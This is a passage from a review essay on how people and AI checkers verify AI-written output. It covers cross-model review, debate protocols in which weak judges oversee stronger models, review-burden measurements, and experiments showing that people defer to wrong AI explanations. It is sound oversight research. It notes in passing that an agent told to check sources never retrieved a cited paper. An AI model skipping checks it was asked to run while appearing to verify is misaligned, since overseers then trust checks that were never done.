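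Using a reviewer from another company reduces the overlap between the two models' errors, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models from five families and read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But different-family pairs both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, only slightly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the judgments, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Joint errors depend on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors, so a more independent but less accurate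 reviewer may not reduce them.

Users can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Litvak's results seem to conflict with this, since pooling the general-purpose models raised the number of planted errors caught from 71 to 91. But Litvak counted an error as caught if any model mentioned it, whereas a vote keeps only what most models agree on. In the Colombian test, too, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have known which one. Pooling keeps what only one model notices, but the reader then has to sort through everything the models produce.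 The eleven systems Litvak lists made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, although many were probably duplicates.

### What makes a review adversarial

Calling a review adversarial doesn't make it independent of the text's author. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should act as auditors that produce evidence people can check, instead of imitating human reviews and scores. The argument is theoretical, but other researchers have tested features that could make a reviewer such an auditor.

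In Song's test, one review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the difference between that result and the mixed pair's could easily be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer, whether or not it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found fewer errors than Claude did in its own work.

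The results for prose were more encouraging. On the ten tutorials, all the reviewers from other companies, including the cheap one, outscored Claude's reviews of its own text. That suggests that using a different model helps in itself, though ten tutorials are few and Song did not test this comparison for significance. On code, Claude's review of its own work in a new session scored best.

Gathering evidence independently helps when the reviewing model's training didn't cover the subject well. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no advantage in machine learning, where the models' training seems to have covered the literature well. The litigator's recent and obscure cases are probably more like the astrophysics papers.

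A model with access to evidence may not use it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, the same instructions as Skepthical. It wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations but never retrieved a cited paper. When given only a one-sentence request for a report, it wrote no scripts. A user who wants an independent check should therefore make sure the system is required to do it, and look at the record of what the system did.

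Models generally catch more errors when they are told to look for them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that two older models caught 22% of manuscript errors with a prompt focused on verification, up from 12%. In the machine-learning papers used by Zubeldia and colleagues, detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 11% to 51% and GPT-5.5's from 64% to 81%, though GPT-5.5 barely improved in astrophysics.

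It is less clear how many extra false criticisms such instructions cause. The share of flags that were false rose for all three models on the machine-learning papers. For GPT-5.5, the number of false flags fell from 12 to 9, but the total number of flags fell faster. In *Tampered ML*, models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one of the two designs had a flaw, and better still when told the kind of flaw. Every pair in that test contained a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often the same hint would lead a model to report one in a sound design.

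Debate assigns a critic to argue against the proposed answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested it on programming problems and logic puzzles. The same strong model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. Debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The scores improved mostly because the judge rejected wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

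In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two that failed, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critique. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so a user would not need to run a long debate.

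Forcing models to disagree can make judges less accurate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two models gave different answers and at least one was right. When each model had to defend its first answer, weaker judges picked the right one 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. When the models instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their minds, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. However, two cooperating models can also settle on the same wrong answer, leaving the judge no disagreement to examine. The critics in the tests by Elasky and colleagues were also free to agree with the answer, so the evidence favors asking a reviewer to look for faults over requiring it to object.

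## Measurements of how much output a person must still read

As the cost model showed, the litigator can't tell from a tool's overall accuracy how much of her memo she can leave unread. If a tool is wrong about ten of 100 claims but marks 20 as doubtful, and all ten mistakes are among them, she has to read only those 20. Few studies measure this review burden, and those that do count different things.

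### Six tasks from financial firms

In *The Checking Problem*, Prerit Ahuja, an independent researcher, measured how much output a person must still read in six kinds of document work in regulated finance. Four used invented documents with known answers: extracting fields from fund terms, screening names against a list, reconciling account balances and classifying clients under EU rules. The other two used real filings, which models had to summarize or compare. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups, producing 5,093 scored elements, such as fields, matches or claims.

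The plain tool only did the task. The second set-up also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each element. The third did the same, then reread and corrected its own output. Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the least confident elements and stop when errors in the unread ones came to no more than 1% of all elements. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would after a pilot.

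| Set-up | Accuracy | Review burden | Tolerance held | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With a self-check as well | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The fall in required reading from 100% to 49% overstates what citations and confidence levels add. The plain tool was slightly more accurate than the others, but the method assigns full review to any tool that gives no confidence level, whatever its accuracy. Every model extracted every field from the fund documents correctly, even in the plain set-up. A firm that had confirmed this on several hundred fields could reasonably read only some of the rest, because an error rate below 1% already meets the tolerance.

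The same problem affects Ahuja's warning that choosing the cut-off in hindsight understates the burden by a factor of 2.7. That factor comes from the plain tool. For the tool with citations and confidence, the hindsight figure was 40%, not far below 49%.

The lower burdens also came with failures. In three of 20 combinations of model and task, the tool with citations and confidence let through more errors than the tolerance allowed, and a firm using one of those combinations would not have known. The self-checking tool exceeded the tolerance in four combinations, a difference too small to distinguish the two tools, although Ahuja describes it as the only one to do so. The self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

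Confidence was nearly useless for summaries, the task most like the litigator's memo. A correct claim had higher confidence than a wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reviewer who started with the lowest-confidence claims would have found errors only slightly faster than one who read in random order. Summaries were also scored leniently, since a claim passed if the passage it cited appeared in the filing, even if that passage didn't support the claim.

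This is a small study by one author, and the invented documents were cleaner than real ones. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed an implausible result. Ahuja did not time reviewers, so the 49% is a share of elements, not working hours.

### A tolerance that holds only on average

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested more thoroughly whether such tolerances hold. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts, and an automatic scorer marked 49% of them correct. The aim was to let people leave some fields unread, with no more than 10% of those fields wrong.

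With the most practical method, people still had to read 68% of the fields. The error rate among the 32% they could skip averaged 9.6%, within the 10% limit. But when Gurram repeated the procedure on 40 different splits of the receipts, the rate exceeded the limit in 19 of them. A firm normally calibrates its tool once, so it would have had a nearly 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

A more cautious method exceeded the limit in only one split, but it raised the burden to 83%. The strictest method raised it to 94%, and in nearly half of the splits it let people skip nothing. This is difficult partly because mistakes on the same receipt tend to occur together, so 100 fields from a few receipts are weaker evidence than 100 from 100 receipts. On a set of forms where the model was right more often, the practical method let people skip about half of the fields.

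The automatic scorer overcounted errors. When three people checked 149 of the fields that the practical method had accepted, they found two wrong, or 1.3%. With better labels for calibration, people might have been able to skip more fields.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested selective prediction on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

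The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave a combined accuracy of 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had retrieved.

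People judged only 15% of the sentences, and about 9% of the final verdicts were wrong. The reported figures imply that the AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that nobody read. Even if people had judged their 280 sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been about 93.5%. Giving them more sentences wouldn't have helped, because they were less accurate than the AI where it was confident. No way of dividing the work between this AI and these people would have come close to a 1% error tolerance. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the combined accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

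### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested what kind of help works by running ten versions of the task on the doubtful sentences, each with different people. One group had no help. Eight saw some combination of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw a debate in which the AI argued for both possible verdicts. The table gives the results for five of the groups. The accuracy of about 45% is an estimate from the other figures.

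| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to this display didn't prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus for accurate work. People in the debate group may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as in any other version.

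The benefit faded with practice. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment later, unaided people's accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference, probably because experienced raters could find good evidence themselves. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were now much worse than the raters' own, so deferring to it did more harm.

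In this later round, combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotations. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because previous participants could join the experiment that produced the higher figure.

### Why 15% of the sentences took more than 15% of the time

In the first experiment, people rated about 25 sentences an hour across the full set. In the experiment that produced the 91.3% figure, they rated fewer than 15 an hour, on sentences where the AI had low confidence. These sentences were harder, and people also had to read the evidence. Every form of assistance made them slower.

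The majority votes required several people to rate each sentence. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the average in the first experiment, rating the 280 doubtful sentences would take about 104 hours. Rating all 1,918 sentences that many times without assistance would take about 419 hours, so rating the doubtful 15% would take about 25% as long. One person without assistance could read every sentence once in 76 hours, but with much lower accuracy.

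Having one person check each doubtful sentence would take far less time, about 19 hours. If those people were as accurate as individuals were with the evidence, the combined figure would be about 90%. The litigator would normally work this way, but her doubtful citations would probably also take longer to check than the rest. If flagged claims took 1.7 times as long as others, as the rates in these two experiments suggest, the 14 in the earlier worked example would take about four hours instead of two hours and twenty minutes.

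### Clinical text

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that compares each statement in a summary of a patient's record with the record itself. On sentences from AI-written summaries, its best version matched the clinicians' agreed verdicts 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with each other about 85% of the time. These figures don't show how many statements a clinician could safely skip.

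The study gives an idea of how long full checking takes. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements three times each, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. A typical AI summary contained 28 separate claims in 164 words, so checking them all at that pace would take more than an hour. Disputed claims would take longer. When at least one clinician thought a claim from an AI summary was unsupported, agreement fell to about a third.

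In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a person must still read in five kinds of medical summary. They set their checker so that, on average, no more than 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucinated sentence. It flagged 8% to 24% of sentences, depending on the kind of document.

Finding omissions required much more reading. The checker highlights source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. With a target of leaving at most 15% of omissions unhighlighted, it highlighted 26% to 29% of the source for the two kinds of short document and 62% to 72% for the three longer kinds. In one set of discharge records, that meant 236 of 358 sentences. The summaries came from Llama 3.3, an older model that left out a lot, so a better model should leave people less to read. In a preliminary test with 75 reviews, the highlights helped clinicians find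 more omissions but didn't save them time.

Even when a checker flags few claims, many of the flags can be false alarms. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions and a smaller model check each claim against the guidelines. They audited all 606 claims that the checker rejected, and only 284 (47%) were real errors. They also estimate that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, based on a physician's review of 100 of them. A person relying on this checker would therefore spend about half of the review on false alarms, and the error rate would probably still exceed a 1% tolerance. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the real errors. Three runs together found 71% to 80%, but more runs also produce more flags for a person to review.

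People may have to read much more of a text than they correct. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. The review took no less time, because the physicians were responsible for the whole report and had to check all of it.

People who read everything can still miss errors. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of them. Some of the additional findings may be false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the result. Still, a tool that misses a few errors may do no worse than a tired clinician who reads every line.

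### Data extracted from papers and applications

Evidence synthesis, which combines the results of many studies, requires researchers to copy a lot of information from papers into structured records. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a model drafted the records and the researchers checked every one against its paper. In the first round, they changed at least one of the 13 coded fields in 31 of 68 records (46%). If mistakes were independent, an error rate of less than 5% per field would produce that result, so the same output could look very unreliable when measured by record but fairly good when measured by field. Some mistakes were systematic. For example, the model accepted a paper's description of its data as "real-world" instead of applying the researchers' own definition.

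*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) uses a judge model to direct people to the records most likely to need correction. In one test, people agreed with the judge's verdict on 96 of 112 records extracted from chemistry papers. That is encouraging, but as with VeriFact, agreement alone doesn't show how many records people can leave unread.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 automated field checks, from 200 applications, needed no human intervention. A check counted as needing none if it was correct, or wrong in a way an evaluator would recognize immediately, such as a misplaced digit. An evaluator has to look at a check to know whether it meets that standard, so the other 24% can be identified only after review and is not the share a person must still read.

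### What each study counts

| Study | What a person reads | Share | Errors allowed or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Checking Problem*, with citations and confidence | Elements of the output | 49% | Limit of 1% of all elements, exceeded in 3 of 20 combinations |
| Gurram, practical method | Receipt fields | 68% | Limit of 10% of unread fields, exceeded in 19 of 40 splits |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences | 15% | 9% to 11% of all verdicts wrong |
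| Bedi and colleagues, hallucinations | Summary sentences | 8% to 24% | Up to 15% of summaries with an unflagged hallucination |
| Bedi and colleagues, omissions | Source sentences | 26% to 72% | Up to 15% of omissions unhighlighted |

The 15% and the 49% differ partly because the studies allow very different amounts of error. The studies also measure error differently. Ahuja's 1% limit is a share of all elements, including those the reviewer has read and corrected. Since about half of the elements are unread, the limit allows an error rate of about 2% among the unread ones, which is still much stricter than Gurram's 10%. Bedi and colleagues' limit applies to whole summaries, so a summary with one bad sentence counts the same as a summary with five.

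A share also leaves out how much text there is to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time needed to review each one properly and C is the reviewer time available. If a tool halves L but the firm produces twice as many memos, its lawyers will spend as long checking as before. If the firm produces more than they can check, they have to skip some memos or read each one less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

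## Experiments with people checking AI output

A tool that shortens each check is useful only if people still catch the errors. Several experiments measured both how long people took and how many errors they caught, usually by giving groups of people the same AI output with different kinds of help. The researchers knew which parts were wrong, so they could count the errors that people missed.

### Citations that point to less text

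The simplest kind of help is a more precise citation. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics. For each number, the model wrote a reference to a table cell, and a program filled in the value. Readers could hover over the number to see which cell it came from.

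The researchers then planted errors in some summaries by replacing one statistic with another of nearly the same value. Sixty people each judged four summaries, two with visible references and two without. The references cut the average time by 20% but didn't change how often people found the errors. References can't help with mistakes in the surrounding words, such as a sentence that gives the right score but misdescribes how the game went.

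*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) applied a similar idea to prose. The model selected short passages from its sources and then wrote each sentence from them, so each citation pointed to a few lines instead of a whole document. Annotators checking whether the citations supported the text took 22 seconds instead of 47 for summaries, and 35 instead of 59 for answers to questions.

In the summaries, however, the share of sentences with full support fell from 89% to 80%, while in the answers it rose from 88% to 94%. When a short passage doesn't fully support a sentence, the reader has to go back to the document, which takes up some of the time saved. About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. For the rest, the reader might have to search much further.

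### Passages or an explanation

A tool can also assess whether a claim is correct. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared this with two kinds of help that leave the judgment to the reader. They recruited 162 members of the US public and gave them three news articles about wildlife conservation research. For each article, an AI system had answered five questions, such as where the research took place and what it found. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

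On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The AI's real answers were all accurate, so the researchers had the same model write plausible false ones and edited them to match the correct answers in style. Each participant had one of three kinds of help:

- The full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- The three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search.
- A model's explanation. The instructions said that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct.

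| Result | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but they hide a large difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. If exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong, then

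share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance rate + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

By this estimate, people who read the explanation caught about half as many wrong answers as those who read the passages. Irons and colleagues also compared accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and the explanation group did significantly worse than either of the other two groups.

At these rates, a person checking 100 such answers would take about 76 minutes with the full articles and leave eight errors. With passages, it would take 55 minutes and leave six errors. With explanations, it would take 42 minutes but leave 18 errors. The times are approximate because the researchers timed only correct judgments, and mistaken ones may have been quicker or slower.

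But readers of the passages would also reject about 11 of the 70 correct answers, compared with one for readers of the explanations, and somebody would have to look at those answers again. These mistaken rejections matter more when errors are rare. If only five of 100 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the passage group would catch four errors but reject 15 correct answers, while the explanation group would catch two errors and reject two correct answers. The extra lookups would probably be worthwhile for a court filing, but might not be for an internal summary that nobody will act on.

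The explanation group's results also depend on the researchers' prompt, which told the model to justify the answer it was given, correct or not. The model sometimes flagged a wrong answer anyway, but a checker set up to look for faults would presumably have done so more often. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to miss an error when a checker justifies it, but not how often a good checker would justify one.

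All three groups trusted their supporting information about equally, but the explanation group rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group. A favorable explanation from one model seems to have made people trust another model more.

The participants were not experts and had little reason to care about the articles. But the researchers excluded responses from people who had barely opened the help. In ordinary use, those people would accept or reject answers without looking, so the results may overstate how well a typical user would do.

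### An earlier experiment with longer passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off. Its 80 participants judged whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to mislead. Those who read ten passages from Wikipedia took 2.5 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. Those who read an explanation from ChatGPT took one minute and were right 74% of the time. Those with no help were right 59% of the time.

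| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they rarely noticed anything wrong. Showing the passages along with the explanation reduced this over-reliance, but people were no more accurate overall than with the passages alone.

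At the rates in the table, explanations lead to more correct judgments than passages do if the explanations are right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and today's checkers should do much better. If a checker were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in this experiment, people who read its explanations would judge 84% of claims correctly, compared with 78% for people who read passages.

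But anyone who accepted all of that checker's verdicts would be right 95% of the time. Reading the explanations would make people less accurate, because they would reject some correct verdicts and catch few of the wrong ones. People who can't tell when a checker is wrong add little to its accuracy, even if they read its reasons carefully.

In both experiments, showing people evidence saved less time than giving them a verdict, but it led them to miss fewer errors. Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, in which automating the search for information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them less attentive and leaves them knowing less about the case. In terms of the cost model, a person who reads a checker's reasoning first is no longer an independent check, because her errors become correlated with the checker's. The results of the Google DeepMind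 study discussed earlier also favored evidence without a verdict, although every kind of help made people slower in that study. Showing people passages saves time only if they would otherwise have to read something longer.

### Longer and more complex answers

The advantage of passages is less certain when an answer draws on several parts of a document. Irons and colleagues separated short factual answers, such as a study's location, from lists and summaries, such as its main finding. On the short answers, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. On the lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

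Readers of the explanation accepted more of these complex answers than the other groups did, while readers of the passages accepted fewer. The passage readers may have accepted fewer because three paragraphs often didn't contain everything in a list, so they rejected correct answers they couldn't confirm. This analysis was unplanned and needs repeating with other material.

Legal citations vary in the same way. The passage the tool selects may be enough for the litigator to confirm that a court enforced a non-compete clause. But if her memo says that the court enforces such clauses only when the employer offered something in return, that condition may be several pages away from the passage. She would then need to read the full opinion, and the tool would have saved her only the time needed to find where to start.

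### Doubt that did not lead to more editing

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed display of evidence with people accustomed to reading research. Their system splits a chatbot's answers into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims that the answer left out.

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They could question a chatbot about four papers, using PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. With PaperTrail, their average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. The researchers measured how much of each draft people kept:

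reliance = 1 − (word changes between draft and final text ÷ length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in their edits didn't clearly change either.

More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. They had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and they found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants who noticed a problem may not have had time to trace it in an unfamiliar interface.

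The result is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, not the drafts people were editing, so participants had to apply any doubts about the answers to the drafts on their own. The measure also counts changed words, so correcting one false number would hardly affect it. With 26 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it shows that making experienced researchers more skeptical may not be enough to make them change the text.

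In their review of experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) explain why such results are hard to interpret. People can doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or use it despite their doubts. Nearly all the experiments recorded whether people relied on the answer, but few directly measured whether they doubted or checked it. An experiment that records only the final decision can't show which step failed, and each failure needs a different remedy.

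### Whether people look at the evidence

Evidence is more useful when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI fact-checker's verdicts or do more research. Participants could click to open two source documents on the same page as the verdict. They named these documents as the most useful information, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

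When a written explanation appeared beside the verdict, people used the documents less. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate, but a convincing wrong explanation would give them no reason to. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents, so those most likely to need the evidence were less likely to use it.

The wording of the task affected behavior too. In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and several read the documents and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers instead asked them whether to use its verdict and set a five-minute limit. A firm that wants independent checks might ask its reviewers what the source says before asking whether they agree with the tool.

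People can also over-rely on AI even when they use a checking tool. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still accepted wrong answers from a chatbot. Some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again, which is likely to repeat its mistake. Participants also treated one agreeing source as enough confirmation. A log showing that someone opened a source or ran a check is therefore weak evidence that they would have noticed an error.

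### Hearing both sides

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to show people the case for and against an answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. This reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate overall than with the retrieved passages.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They recruited participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The copies each defended one of the statements over three turns of up to 100 words.

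The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, people questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. When weaker models acted as judges, debate improved accuracy for some and reduced it for others.

The improvement among people is evidence that opposing arguments can correct a mistaken belief, but their checking was still far from dependable. The group started below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because so many members held false beliefs. Judging by the percentages, it had about 90 members, too few for a final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Each person also had to read up to 600 words to settle one question.

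Combining several people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy, as judgments with a confidence rating of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Only just over a quarter of judgments were rated that high, so most cases would still need another check.

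### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people under conditions closer to everyday use, in which the AI gives its best answer and is usually right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually, but not always, correct.

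In the first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, which was right on three-quarters of the questions when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, so they would have done better by accepting the model's direct answers. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, but in an unplanned analysis, those people were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong.

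Participants in the second study had much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

| Group | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's own answers | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
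| People with GPT-4's answer and a list of points to check | 73% |
| People with no AI help | 73% |

Each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research and was about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer immediately. The lists may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Researching GPT-4's answers also made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong legal answer usually contains several correct statements, and people who look those up will find support for them. Automated citation checks carry the same risk, since confirmed citations may make a reader more confident in a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

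Participants recorded their own guesses before seeing the AI's answer, but this evidently didn't protect them, because a guess made without evidence is easy to abandon. Reading the source before guessing might work better, but neither study tested that.

These results are less encouraging than those of Carro and colleagues, partly because the comparisons differ. An adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. When the AI is right three-quarters of the time, accepting its answers already works fairly well, and any help has to let people reject the wrong answers without also rejecting many right ones. Modern checkers are right even more often, so this second comparison is closer to the litigator's situation. Recchia and colleagues used old models, however, and a current one would probably write better lists of points to check.

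### Would experts do better?

None of these experiments compared how long experts took to check output in their own field when given passages, a verdict or neither. The NASA researchers came closest, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who knew the papers well. It is therefore uncertain whether professionals face as large a trade-off between time and missed errors.

Experts have one clear advantage, since they can answer some questions that the AI gets wrong. In a well-known 2022 experiment, people working with a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that many of the gains came from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the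 rest. A litigator who knows the leading cases could do the same, but this strategy would not protect her from the chatbot's errors on questions she can't answer herself. It also becomes less useful as models answer more questions correctly.

Experience may also change which kinds of help are useful. A specialist who can find the right page of an opinion in seconds may, like the practiced raters in the Google DeepMind study, gain little from retrieved passages and lose more by deferring to an automated verdict.

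In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, even participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer became more confident in wrong answers. Professionals face much larger penalties than a lost bonus, but they also work under deadlines, and the NASA researchers complained mainly of time pressure.

Individual ability may matter more than the kind of help people get. Two of the ten people who worked without AI in that study scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others in the group of ten scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone else in the study. With only ten people, this spread could be partly luck. But if the differences reflect ability, giving everyone the same AI answer may bring weak checkers up to the AI's level while holding back the strongest.

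General warnings seem to do little for trained people. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, and the standard notice that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on whether they followed the advice. In another experiment, however, descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For the litigator, a note that her tool often confuses a court's holding with the losing side's argument would be more useful than a reminder to check everything.

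## Records and surveys of checking in courts, research and offices

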